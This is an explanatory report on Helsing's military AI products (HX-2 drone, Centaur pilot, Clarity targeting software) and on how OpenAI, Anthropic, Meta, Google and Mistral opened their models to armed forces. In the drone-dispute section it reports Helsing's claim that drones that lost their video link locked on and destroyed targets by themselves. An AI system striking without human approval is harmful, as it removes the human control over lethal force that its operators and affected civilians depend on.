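# Helsing and the AI industry's turn toward military work

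## Helsing's founding, products and rules

Helsing is a German company that builds artificial intelligence for the armed forces of democracies. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in Munich in March 2021, when most leading AI companies avoided weapons work. By 2026 several of those companies had military contracts, and the dispute had shifted to who may limit how armed forces use the technology.

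The earlier reluctance came largely from one contract. In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage as part of finding targets. Engineer Liz Fong-Jones told colleagues about it in an internal blog post, according to *The Great Google Revolt*, and many engineers feared that the military would use their work to pick targets to kill. Meredith Whittaker, then a researcher at Google, thought that if the company had done this without dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line". About 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned.

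Google chose not to renew the contract. It then published a set of AI principles and pledged, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. (It dropped that pledge in February 2025.)

Reil drew the opposite lesson from the episode, telling Wired in 2023 that Google's refusal and Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea helped move him to found Helsing. He was a computational biologist who had built and sold a video game company. Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry, and Köhler was a machine learning engineer. Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024) summarises a long podcast interview in which Reil called Crimea a turning point because a country had acted on its territorial ambitions and faced few consequences. He said the founders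 expected Russia to invade Ukraine and China to invade Taiwan. Russia's full-scale invasion came eleven months after they started the company. Reil gave both interviews after that invasion had made the founding story more appealing, so they are weaker evidence of his thinking in 2021 than a document from that year would be.

Helsing is a defence AI company, founded to build AI for armed forces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop general-purpose models, which anyone can use to write, program and answer questions, and which armies may later adapt for military use. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

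Helsing trained the acoustic models in Lura, its underwater software, on terabytes of sound from the sea, and naval sonar operators showed the company how people do the job. No frontier model was prepared this way. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, told Nolan that the company's models are not "specifically trained or evaluated" for uses such as mass surveillance, and that language models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone. Staff expectations also differ. One former Google employee, who resigned over Maven, said that people working on general-purpose technology had not expected to work for a defence contractor. People who apply to Helsing know that it does military work, and the company says nearly all of them bring up ethics at the interview.

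The two kinds of company also control the use of their products differently. A developer with millions of customers cannot vet each one, so it publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. Helsing deals with governments one at a time and relies mainly on choosing which ones to supply.

A system has a human *in* the loop if a person must approve each consequential action, such as a strike, and a human *on* the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The faster the system works, the less time the supervisor has to intervene, which makes the supervision less useful. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, the political scientist Frank Sauer defines autonomous weapons by two "critical functions", selecting a target and engaging it. A weapon is autonomous to the extent that people hand those functions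 to the machine. By that test, a drone that steers itself around a hill is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for a person to choose the target and order the strike.

### From sensor software to weapons

Helsing began with software alone. In the World Economic Forum's *Helsing*, the company says it turns "unstructured sensor data into information advantage for democratic governments". This is called sensor fusion. In Altra, the company's system for land combat, a ground station merges reports from reconnaissance drones, human spotters and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, which provides target data for artillery, mortars and rocket launchers. A related program, Cirra, assesses threats in real time for the electronic warfare version of the Eurofighter jet.

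People still make all the decisions with software of this kind, at least formally. Scherf argues that it gives soldiers more time for those decisions because they no longer have to sift through reconnaissance pictures one by one. He made the argument in an interview with Der Spiegel, which appears in English in osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO’s Eastern Flank*.

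In December 2024 Helsing announced the HX-2, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it). Reil explained the move partly by saying that some software needs hardware to carry it, and that Helsing had looked for a Western manufacturer able to build strike drones in very large numbers without finding one. The company decided to make the airframe simple and cheap and put the complexity into the software. According to Defence Industry Europe's *HX-2*, the drone has a range of up to 100 kilometres, can fly in swarms, and has on-board AI to withstand jamming. The AI uses camera images and stored maps, so the drone can navigate without satellites. One operator controls it from a laptop.

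At Helsing's first press day, in July 2025, Simon Brunjes, a former German soldier who runs the company's land business, said that a person must approve every attack. If the drone loses contact, its program aborts the attack and sends it back to the last point where it had a connection, and a person must then decide again. Brunjes told journalists that he had seen targets near the front in Ukraine that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic (Resilience Media, *The Long Read*, 2025).

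This rule makes the HX-2 less useful in combat. Its on-board AI is designed to overcome jamming, but jamming also breaks contact, so a drone that could carry on without a link turns back and loses part of its advantage when it is most needed. Brunjes also said that removing the human is technically possible and that Helsing had decided against it on moral grounds, which means the limit is set by the drone's programming. Marischka, who writes for a German group critical of the arms industry, reads the company's product claims to mean that the HX-2 can act largely independently of human control. The two accounts are compatible, because Brunjes describes how Helsing sets the drone up and Marischka describes what it could do.

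Helsing next moved into piloting with Centaur, an AI agent that flies a fighter aircraft by turning sensor data into manoeuvres. In May and June 2025, it flew a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab, against an older Gripen flown by a human. They fought beyond visual range, where pilots detect each other only through sensors and use long-range missiles. According to Saab, a pilot stayed on board the Gripen E, and Centaur cued that pilot to fire. The trial did not settle which side flew better.

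Helsing makes larger claims about its AI's performance in simulation. At the press day, two AI jets beat two retired fighter pilots in simulators, and one of the jets dodged a missile at the last instant. Stephanie Lingemann, who runs the air business, said that no person could have calculated so late a turn. She added that an AI pilot can gather a million hours of flight training in 72 hours, while an experienced human retires with about 5,000. Helsing ran the demonstration on its own simulators, and simulated hours are not equivalent to real ones. But even if Helsing exaggerates the AI's skill, its speed limits human control, because nobody can approve manoeuvres that take place in fractions of a second. A person could still decide whether the jet may shoot, or perhaps only whether it may enter the fight.

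Helsing presented the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet, in September 2025, with a first flight planned for 2027 and service from 2029. It should weigh about four tonnes and carry up to 500 kilograms of weapons, with Centaur flying it alone or as one of a swarm. In the Gripen, the person who decided whether to fire was on board. For the CA-1, any such decision has to be sent by radio, so the question of what happens when the link breaks, which Brunjes answered for the HX-2, also applies to this much larger weapon.

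Helsing returned to software with Clarity, launched in Berlin on November 11, 2026, which is much more directly involved in strikes than its earlier software. hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) calls it targeting software, for detecting and assigning targets. It takes in sensor feeds, open sources, written reports and data from the systems a military unit already uses. Hundreds of AI agents search this material for forces, sites and positions, using a shared data model and body of evidence. A person reviews what they find. Clarity then prepares the information for engaging a target with whichever weapon suits it, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026).

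Helsing's safeguards for Clarity are more detailed than those for any of its earlier products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that the software nominates a target only if independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms. The operator chooses each asset to engage and authorises every hand-off to a weapon, and the system logs each decision under the operator's name. This is the company's description at launch. Helsing did not disclose whether any military uses Clarity yet, so outsiders cannot know how long operators spend on a nomination or how often they reject one. Because the operator chooses from what the agents have put forward, a good part of selecting the target has, in Sauer's terms, already moved to the machine before a person looks at the screen.

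Five years after Helsing's founding, its product Clarity was competing with the market leader, Maven, now a product of the American software company Palantir. Maven grew out of the project that Google left in 2018, and Google's refusal to do that work had helped inspire Helsing's founding.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, has warned that software that gives commanders a better awareness of the battlefield creates pressure to connect it to weapons. Each step is easy to justify, because once a system finds a target in seconds, the minutes people spend passing on the coordinates start to look like the problem. Helsing's history fits the warning well. Altra supplied a picture of the battlefield and target data, and the HX-2 connects to Altra. Lin feared this connection as a side effect, but Helsing now uses it as a selling point. Scherf introduced Clarity by saying it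 was important "to connect what is seen to what is struck". One company's products cannot show that the pressure is general, and Helsing would answer that it planned the link and keeps a person between the software and the weapons.

### Who may buy, and who decides

Helsing sells only to democracies and uses what it calls quantitative and qualitative guidelines to decide which countries count. In the podcast interview, Reil said the quantitative part is The Economist's democracy index, which scores countries on their political systems. Countries near the top or bottom of the index are easy cases, he said. For those in the middle, Recall lists further considerations, among them a change of government, membership in democratic alliances and the likely effect on other democracies. Reil considers export law too static to settle the question alone. Staff discuss hard cases in ethics workshops,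 including the decision to develop software for strike drones.

This is more of a procedure than many arms makers describe in public, but outsiders cannot check it because the company's published guidelines include no cut-off score and no list of countries Helsing has turned down. The rule also applies at the moment of sale, and the buyer's government may change while the country still has the drones. Clarity runs on servers that the customer owns, which suits armies that want control of their own data but gives Helsing less chance to notice or stop misuse.

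Helsing's other rules for its technology exclude face recognition, keep decisions on the use of force with people, and require built-in pauses that make operators reflect before they act. The pauses address a real weakness in human oversight. Helsing says that a person's ability to scrutinise AI depends heavily on mental load, fatigue, screen design and how reliable the AI seems. The last factor is a problem for any company with a good product, because an operator who has seen the system get it right two hundred times will probably check the next case less carefully. In late 2024, Reil also expected that a single operator would soon control several drones, which would increase both the mental load and the number of decisions. Pauses protect the operator's judgment, but they also slow down a system that the customer bought for its speed.

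In 2023, when Helsing made no weapons of any kind, Reil told Wired that the company does not make autonomous weapons. Helsing has since produced a strike drone that could attack without a person if the company reprogrammed it, and has designed a pilotless combat jet. The German newsroom Correctiv now describes Helsing's drones and aircraft simply as autonomous. When Der Spiegel asked Scherf about criticism of such weapons in 2026, he replied, "We do not build autonomous killer machines" (in the English version carried by osna.fm), and added that no machine makes a decision for itself.

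Taken literally, the second half of Scherf's claim is wrong, because Centaur decides when to turn and the HX-2 decides how to get home. He presumably meant the decision to kill. Read that way, his claim agrees with everything Helsing has said about how its products work. Reil's 2023 statement also holds, provided that "autonomous weapon" refers to how a weapon is set up rather than what it can do.

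Helsing made its present rule, which keeps a human in every decision, for the war in Ukraine, and has said it might not keep the rule in a bigger war. Brunjes told Resilience Media that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", since a side that keeps a human in every decision might lose to one that does not. Scherf considers the European debate about autonomous systems too cautious, and in Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* he calls restraint without the ability to act "nothing more than weakness". Helsing's rule is also stricter than the position of the German government, whose armed forces already buy from the company. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reports that Germany considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and is pressing for more latitude internationally.

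## How AI companies opened their models to armed forces

Between January 2024 and January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the French company Mistral AI all opened their technology to armed forces. Unlike Helsing, which never banned military work, these developers of general-purpose models had earlier adopted bans or pledges that kept them away from it. Their methods of opening up differed; for example, OpenAI rewrote its rules for everyone, while Mistral still published a ban on military use that did not apply to its military customers. The method determines which limits survive and how much outsiders can find out about them.

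### OpenAI's rewritten usage policy

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the same week. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's update only as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

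OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix at first gave the same reason, telling The Intercept that a principle like "Don't harm others" is easy to grasp and applies in many contexts. In a second email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions". The second explanation is much more convincing, because the old ban was clear and Felix declined to say whether the new one covered all military use.

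The new wording did not rule out the many things an army does besides building and firing weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, predicted that OpenAI would now be able to support military infrastructure as long as it avoided weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Much of what happens in war is legal, and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety.

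It is less clear how much the old ban had achieved. In 2023, as the Pentagon's interest grew, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Custom ChatGPT bots on OpenAI's site suggested that American military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. For uses like these, the rewrite probably allowed what personnel were already doing.

In October 2024, OpenAI set out a procedure for its product policy and national security teams to review each proposed use (OpenAI, 2024). Six weeks later it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence technology company, to improve defences against drones. According to Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and help its systems to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats".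 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work would protect American military personnel.

This put the remaining weapons ban under strain almost immediately. A system that brings down drones is a weapon by most definitions, even if its targets are machines. The two companies said the models would combine urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their awareness of the situation, all of which happens before anyone shoots. By that description, OpenAI could say it was not building a weapon, but it was contributing to a system that included one, the kind of work Suchman had predicted eleven months earlier. Helsing's early battlefield software also contributed to such systems without being a weapon itself.

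In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a pilot to improve administration, with examples such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's announcement, which the procurement database HigherGov reproduces, describes prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an OpenAI official said that all uses had to comply with the company's ban on developing or using weapons. The accounts are compatible, since the ban still allows much warfighting work, but OpenAI's post did not disclose that the contract covered warfighting.

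The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 when it awarded OpenAI the contract, about one percent of the ceiling. In March 2026 HigherGov still listed a total of about $2 million, though the end date had moved to June 2027. OpenAI claimed $10 billion in annual recurring revenue at the time of the award, so the commitment equaled 0.02 percent of one year's revenue.

*The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) argues the usual commercial explanation, that developers turned to the Pentagon because they had to show returns on very large investments. OpenAI's contract complicates this explanation because it paid next to nothing. If the explanation is right, OpenAI was betting on later contracts. "Once you get in, you want to expand," a former Pentagon official told Hays.

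OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October of that year, banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, and barred "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In less than two years, OpenAI had replaced a prohibition on military use with a requirement to get approval first. Under the version in force since November 20, 2026, OpenAI may also grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", case by case. The text does not rule out exceptions to the weapons ban, and it requires customers to preserve human judgment over decisions that include the use of force. This requirement suggests that OpenAI expects some customers to use its models close to those decisions.

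### Anthropic's contractual exceptions

Since 2024, Anthropic had been granting contractual exceptions, which permitted particular governments to do what its usage policy forbade to other customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6 of that year, forbade customers to use its Claude models to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons" or for "battlefield management applications". The same document allowed Anthropic to sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

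Anthropic's first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the tiers in Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because governments have unique needs, missions and legal powers, and because AI could help elected governments serve their people and promote peace.

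A company that works this way can allow one agency a specific use without opening its models to every army and arms maker. But contracts, unlike usage policies, are usually not public, so outsiders depend on whatever summary the company chooses to give. The 2024 policy also made Anthropic the only judge of whether the safeguards were good enough.

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business made Claude available to American intelligence and defence agencies inside Palantir's software. According to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, it ran in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which can hold information classified up to "secret". Anthropic and Palantir said that Claude would find patterns in large amounts of data, speed up document review and help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations". Anthropic enforces its usage policy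 partly by monitoring what customers do, but it presumably sees much less when officials use Claude through Palantir on a classified system.

Companies train models like Claude to refuse certain requests, and a contract that permits the work does not remove those refusals. An analyst authorized to read a secret document might still find that the model refused to work with it. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced custom models for agencies that work in classified settings, which "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic said that these models had passed the same safety tests as its others.

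The listed uses now included strategic planning and operational support as well as intelligence analysis, which went well beyond the previous year's trafficking and early-warning examples. Someone who followed only the general usage policy would have missed the change, because the clause on government contracts was broad enough to cover both sets of uses.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was to build prototypes by further training its models on the Pentagon's data, and to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. It justified the work by saying that democracies must keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. OpenAI had made much the same argument in October 2024, and Helsing's founders had based their company on it.

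Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers became more explicit over time. The *Usage Policy* in force in late 2026 forbids software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and forbids mounting weapons on drones. Those terms do not allow a company to build something like Helsing's Clarity on Claude. For a government, however, the contract determines which uses are allowed, which is why the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about contract language.

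### Meta's licence and Google's principles

Meta had much less control to give up because its Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them independently. Meta cannot see how an army uses a downloaded model, and it cannot switch the model off. Its main control was the licence, and Hays reports that Meta at first prohibited military use. In November 2024 it permitted American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and it later gave allied governments permission too. Meta said this would contribute to security and help keep American open models ahead of Chinese ones.

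Meta's permission mattered to organisations that respect its licence, above all large contractors with legal departments. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists fourteen partners that were to build Llama into government systems for logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and tracking terrorists' finances, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. The software itself did not change, and an army willing to ignore the licence could already have been running Llama.

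One of the partners, Scale AI, fine-tuned Llama 3 into a version called Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses. The contractor can do this fine-tuning on its own machines, and the resulting model can run on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet. If Meta changed its mind, it could write a stricter licence for its next model, but it would have no technical way to recall the copies already in use.

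After Project Maven, Google made a different type of pledge, which restricted what Google itself would build. As Hays quotes it, Google would not pursue "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google had reportedly gone further when it bought DeepMind in 2014, promising never to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. In February 2025, it replaced the weapons pledge with more general language about human oversight, international law and human rights. Google executives cited the global competition over AI, in which they wanted democracies to lead.

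The deletion probably made less possible than the headlines suggested, at least for Gemini. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so Google could have sold Gemini to the Pentagon for office work, and perhaps for intelligence analysis, with the pledge still in place. In November 2024, three months before the change, Hays wrote that the policy left "plenty of wiggle room" and that parts of the Pentagon were already testing Google's models. The old wording would have been a much bigger obstacle to a product designed for targeting.

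Employees could also hold managers to the pledge. DeepMind staff signed a letter against military work in the summer of 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). After February 2025, anyone who wrote such a letter had no explicit promise on weapons to cite. Five months later, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received Pentagon awards for advanced AI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). In 2026, Google accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law allows.

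### The limited scope of Mistral's ban

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), effective November 28 of that year, prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare", which it lists as examples of activities with a high risk of physical harm. The wording is nearly identical to the passage that OpenAI had deleted almost two years earlier. Yet eighteen days after Mistral's policy took effect, the French armed forces ministry gave formal notice of a framework agreement with the company.

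The policy's section on scope exempts Mistral products "deployed on a customer's infrastructure, on the infrastructure of our partners", as well as the company's open-source models. An officer who used Mistral's public chatbot to work on a battle plan would therefore break the policy, but could put the same request to the same model on the ministry's own servers without breaking it. *Policy Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments*, from the policy-monitoring service ConductAtlas, found the exclusion still in place in May 2026 and lists it as unique among the 325 platforms the service tracks.

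Customers who run the models themselves have separate terms. The version that Mistral AI (2026) put into effect in March does not ban military use and refers to the usage policy only for products that generate audio. Customers must report how much they use the models and tell Mistral if anyone gains unauthorised access to the models' parameters. Once a year, with ten business days' notice, Mistral may audit customers and access their premises and computers. If it finds unauthorised use, it can charge additional fees or order them to destroy unauthorised copies.

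These terms protect Mistral's revenue and its product. Military customers probably negotiate their own version, since a defence ministry is unlikely to allow a supplier's auditor onto a classified network. Individual contracts could also contain limits on use that Mistral has not published.

France's agreement with Mistral runs for three years under AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency. It covers the armed services and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission CEA, the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. They get access to models, assistants, document-processing tools and custom agents, which they can run on their own premises or in a private cloud. The ministry did not disclose the agreement's value. France has not published a list of uses, but Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*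 predicts that the army will start with staff work, such as summarising orders and intelligence notes, translating manuals and searching maintenance records. The outlet inferred this from Mistral's products and the breadth of the agreement.

France chose Mistral largely to avoid depending on American suppliers, whose data may be subject to American law. It also wanted to keep sensitive material under its own control. Running the models on its own machines helps it do that, and also puts the ministry's use outside Mistral's ban. Any army with secrets to protect will want the same arrangement, so the ban is least likely to apply to armies, even though it describes their work.

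Defence accounts for 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), and the company has active contracts for the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. AFP adds that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones and other weapons, which would take the company into the market of its partner Helsing. Mistral is open about all of this, but its usage policy is misleading to anyone who reads it as a description of what the company does.

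The following table sets out the main step each company took, what it still prohibited afterwards and how its models reached military users.

| Company | Instrument | Date | Remaining prohibition | Route to the military user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rewritten usage policy | January 10, 2024 | Developing or using weapons | Anduril partnership (December 2024), Pentagon contract (June 2025) |
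| Anthropic | Contractual exceptions for selected agencies | June 2024 | Design or use of weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations | Palantir's classified platform (November 2024), Claude Gov (June 2025), Pentagon agreement (July 2025) |
| Meta | Permission to use open-weight models | November 2024 | Military use by anyone outside the permission | Downloaded models, often adapted by contractors such as Scale AI |
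| Google | Removal of a pledge from its AI principles | February 2025 | No explicit ban on weapons in the principles | Pentagon award (July 2025) |
| Mistral AI | Usage policy with limited scope | In force by November 2025 | Military use on Mistral's own platform | Models on the customer's servers, including under the French agreement (December 2025) |

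## Whether Helsing led the industry's turn

Helsing may seem to have led the AI industry's turn toward military work, since it was nearly three years old when OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. "Led" could mean that Helsing is a good example of the turn, that it started military work early, or that it helped cause the turn.

Journalists mostly treat Helsing as an example of a wider trend. Börsen-Zeitung's *AI for warfare pushes ESG to one side*, on the company's 2024 funding round, called it "just one of many new defence start-ups" that had attracted venture capital since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Helsing fits that boom well, but it is less like OpenAI or Google because it had no ban on military or weapons work to drop.

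Helsing was early for Europe. When it started in 2021, most venture capital firms would not invest in European defence, according to the Kyiv Post. In the United States, however, Palantir had been selling software to intelligence agencies since the 2000s, and Anduril had been building military technology since 2017. Praise for Helsing tends to concern its rank in the industry, but a company that arrived late could also rank highly. Ukrinform called it "a leading innovator in Europe's defense industry", and Helsing (2026) calls itself "Europe's leading defence AI company".

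None of these sources claims that Helsing caused the turn. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025), in *To Fight Drone Wars, EU Needs Tech-Style Finance*, credits "the aggression of Vladimir Putin's Russia" and mentions Google's relaxed ban in the same passage. Helsing's founders talk about leadership as something still to come, and in October 2025 Reil predicted that Europe would overtake the United States in deploying autonomous systems. Helsing could still have had an unreported influence, most plausibly through money, people or technology.

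### Money and the Spotify boycott

In November 2021, Prima Materia, the investment company of Spotify's founder Daniel Ek, led a €100 million funding round for Helsing. Some musicians called for a boycott of Spotify because they did not want streaming revenue to support military technology. The investment came from Ek's company rather than from Spotify, but Ek owed much of his fortune to Spotify.

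| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Prominent investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | €100 million | – | Prima Materia |
| September 2023 | €209 million | – | General Catalyst |
| July 2024 | €450 million | about €5 billion | General Catalyst, Accel, Lightspeed, Saab |
| June 2025 | €600 million | €12 billion | Prima Materia |
| July 2026 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | Dragoneer, Lightspeed, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan |

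Helsing's first funding round came three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The second came 22 months after the first, when the war was in its second year. The first round is the best evidence that Helsing was ahead of investors' opinion, but it depended heavily on one wealthy backer and supplied only about 7 percent of the money Helsing had raised by June 2025.

By 2024, the environmental, social and governance concerns that had kept many investors out of the arms business "hardly play[ed] a role any more", according to Börsen-Zeitung. Olson quotes figures from the research firm Dealroom showing that defence technology's share of European venture funding rose from less than 1 percent before 2020 to 6.2 percent in 2025. Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* notes that the German drone maker Quantum Systems raised $1.2 billion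 a week before Helsing's 2026 round.

When money reaches a whole sector at once, a common cause is more likely than the example of one company, and Börsen-Zeitung's account of the German boom points to the war. Helsing's high valuation may have made it easier for other start-ups to raise money, but testing that would take evidence from their investors.

The 2026 round was first reported at $1.2 billion and grew by half without any change in the valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*. Much of the money was American, although Helsing says that it remains mostly European-owned. Reil himself did not take investors' enthusiasm as proof of quality. In Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025), he said that 80 percent of the continent's defence start-ups "probably won't make it". (Helsing, as the best funded of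 them, would be well placed to buy the others.)

The protests continued throughout. Ek's second large investment set off another wave of boycotts in 2025, and the French newspaper La Brèche was still covering the controversy in September 2026 (*IA dans les playlists et financement de drones*). That November, Helsing launched Clarity at Kraftwerk, a Berlin building closely associated with electronic music. Kirn (2026) reports in *Berlin's largest electronic music venue, now a stage for debuting military AI* that the venue's head of sales took sole responsibility and apologised.

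None of this kept Helsing from raising money. Google's engineers had more leverage in 2018 because Google needed them to do the work. Helsing does not need musicians, and Spotify has more than 700 million active users, so losing a few artists put little pressure on Ek.

### Researchers and the Mistral partnership

Antoine Bordes, who had helped run Meta's AI research laboratory, is the clearest example of someone moving from a large AI laboratory to Helsing. By February 2025 he was Helsing's vice president for AI. He is now its chief scientist and heads Area 9, a research unit meant to turn basic research into military capabilities faster, according to Munich Startup's *Helsing is reaching for Europe's robotics future with Area 9 and RX-1*.

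His move shows that Helsing could recruit a senior researcher from a frontier laboratory, but not that Helsing changed the laboratory he left. For that, other researchers would have to follow in numbers that worried their managers, or return with new views about military work, and one career does not establish either. A more recent senior hire, the chief commercial officer Frank Dirksen, came from the arms maker Rheinmetall.

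A more direct connection is technological. On February 10, 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Helsing and Mistral announced that they would jointly develop vision-language-action models. The Next Web's *Europe boosts military AI as Mistral and Helsing form defence tech alliance* (2025) describes these models as combining visual perception, language understanding and outputs for robotics.

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs commands for a machine. An operator might tell a drone to follow a road and look for trucks. The model processes that instruction together with the current image, produces a movement command, and repeats the cycle with the next image. A person can read a chatbot's text before acting on it, but a vision-language-action model can move the machine directly, so its designers have to add any step at which a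 person approves the action.

Helsing (2025) promised that the models would let defence systems understand their surroundings, "communicate naturally with operators" and support faster, more reliable decisions. The companies did not disclose the financial terms or which military systems would use the models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 112.ua in *Merger of Mistral and Helsing for Defense Projects*.

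Fourteen months later, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) repeated almost every point of the announcement and named no finished product. Munich Startup's account of Area 9 lists ETH Zurich and the French institute INRIA as the first partners for its new research robot, and does not mention Mistral. It is unconfirmed whether Clarity uses Mistral's models, though its hundreds of AI agents would make it an obvious place for them. Publicly, the partnership still consists mostly of promises, though the two companies may have delivered something in secret, which would be normal for military work.

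Helsing's partnership with Mistral came too late to have started the turn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already let armed forces use their models, and the French defence minister had already said that the military planned to use Mistral's software. *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop LLMs for defence* (Sraders, 2025) links the deal to European worries about American and Chinese power, and to doubts about how Mistral would compete after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The deal gave Mistral a well-known defence partner while it faced those doubts. Mistral has since found other partners, including Airbus, and their agreement includes military aerospace (Airbus, 2026).

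### Disputed drones and German contracts

Helsing might also have led by showing that AI weapons work, but its record on that is disputed. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported complaints about the HF-1, a plywood strike drone that Helsing supplied to Ukraine before the HX-2. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* gives the details. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian officer, put the price at €16,700, compared with at most €2,200 for a similar drone. Helsing's manufacturing partner had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If the €16,700 and €1,800 figures are right, the software and Helsing's margin made up about 90% of the price.

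Soldiers also complained that the software performed worse than that of much cheaper drones. But Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, said that Helsing's Altra software had problems but now worked very well, at distances of up to 75 kilometres.

Brunjes denied that the drone cost as much as Karpiuk said, but did not give the actual price. He said that the German and Ukrainian defence ministries had accepted Helsing's pricing, and that drones with its software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost. That figure is a best case, so it does not help much in judging the drones' value.

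Helsing also said that it knew of cases in which a drone had lost its video link, locked on to the target by itself and destroyed it. Three months later, Brunjes told journalists that an HX-2 aborts its attack if it loses contact. Both statements can be true if they concern different drones, or if a person had approved the target before the video failed. But Helsing was defending its software by citing the kind of independent action that its later rule restricts.

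The next dispute, in January 2026, was about the HX-2. Bloomberg had seen a November 2025 presentation from Germany's defence ministry, according to which only 25 percent of the drones launched in frontline tests by a Ukrainian regiment. According to the Kyiv Post's account, the drones also lacked the AI components for guidance and for finding targets by sight, and about 40 percent of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's stocks. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources also said jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

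Helsing (2026) replied that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It also cited hit rates at or near 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but none of those countries has Ukraine's frontline jamming. Helsing separately rejected the claim that many drones failed at take-off. The hit rates do not support that denial if they count only drones that got into the air. Outsiders would need the test data to decide who is right.

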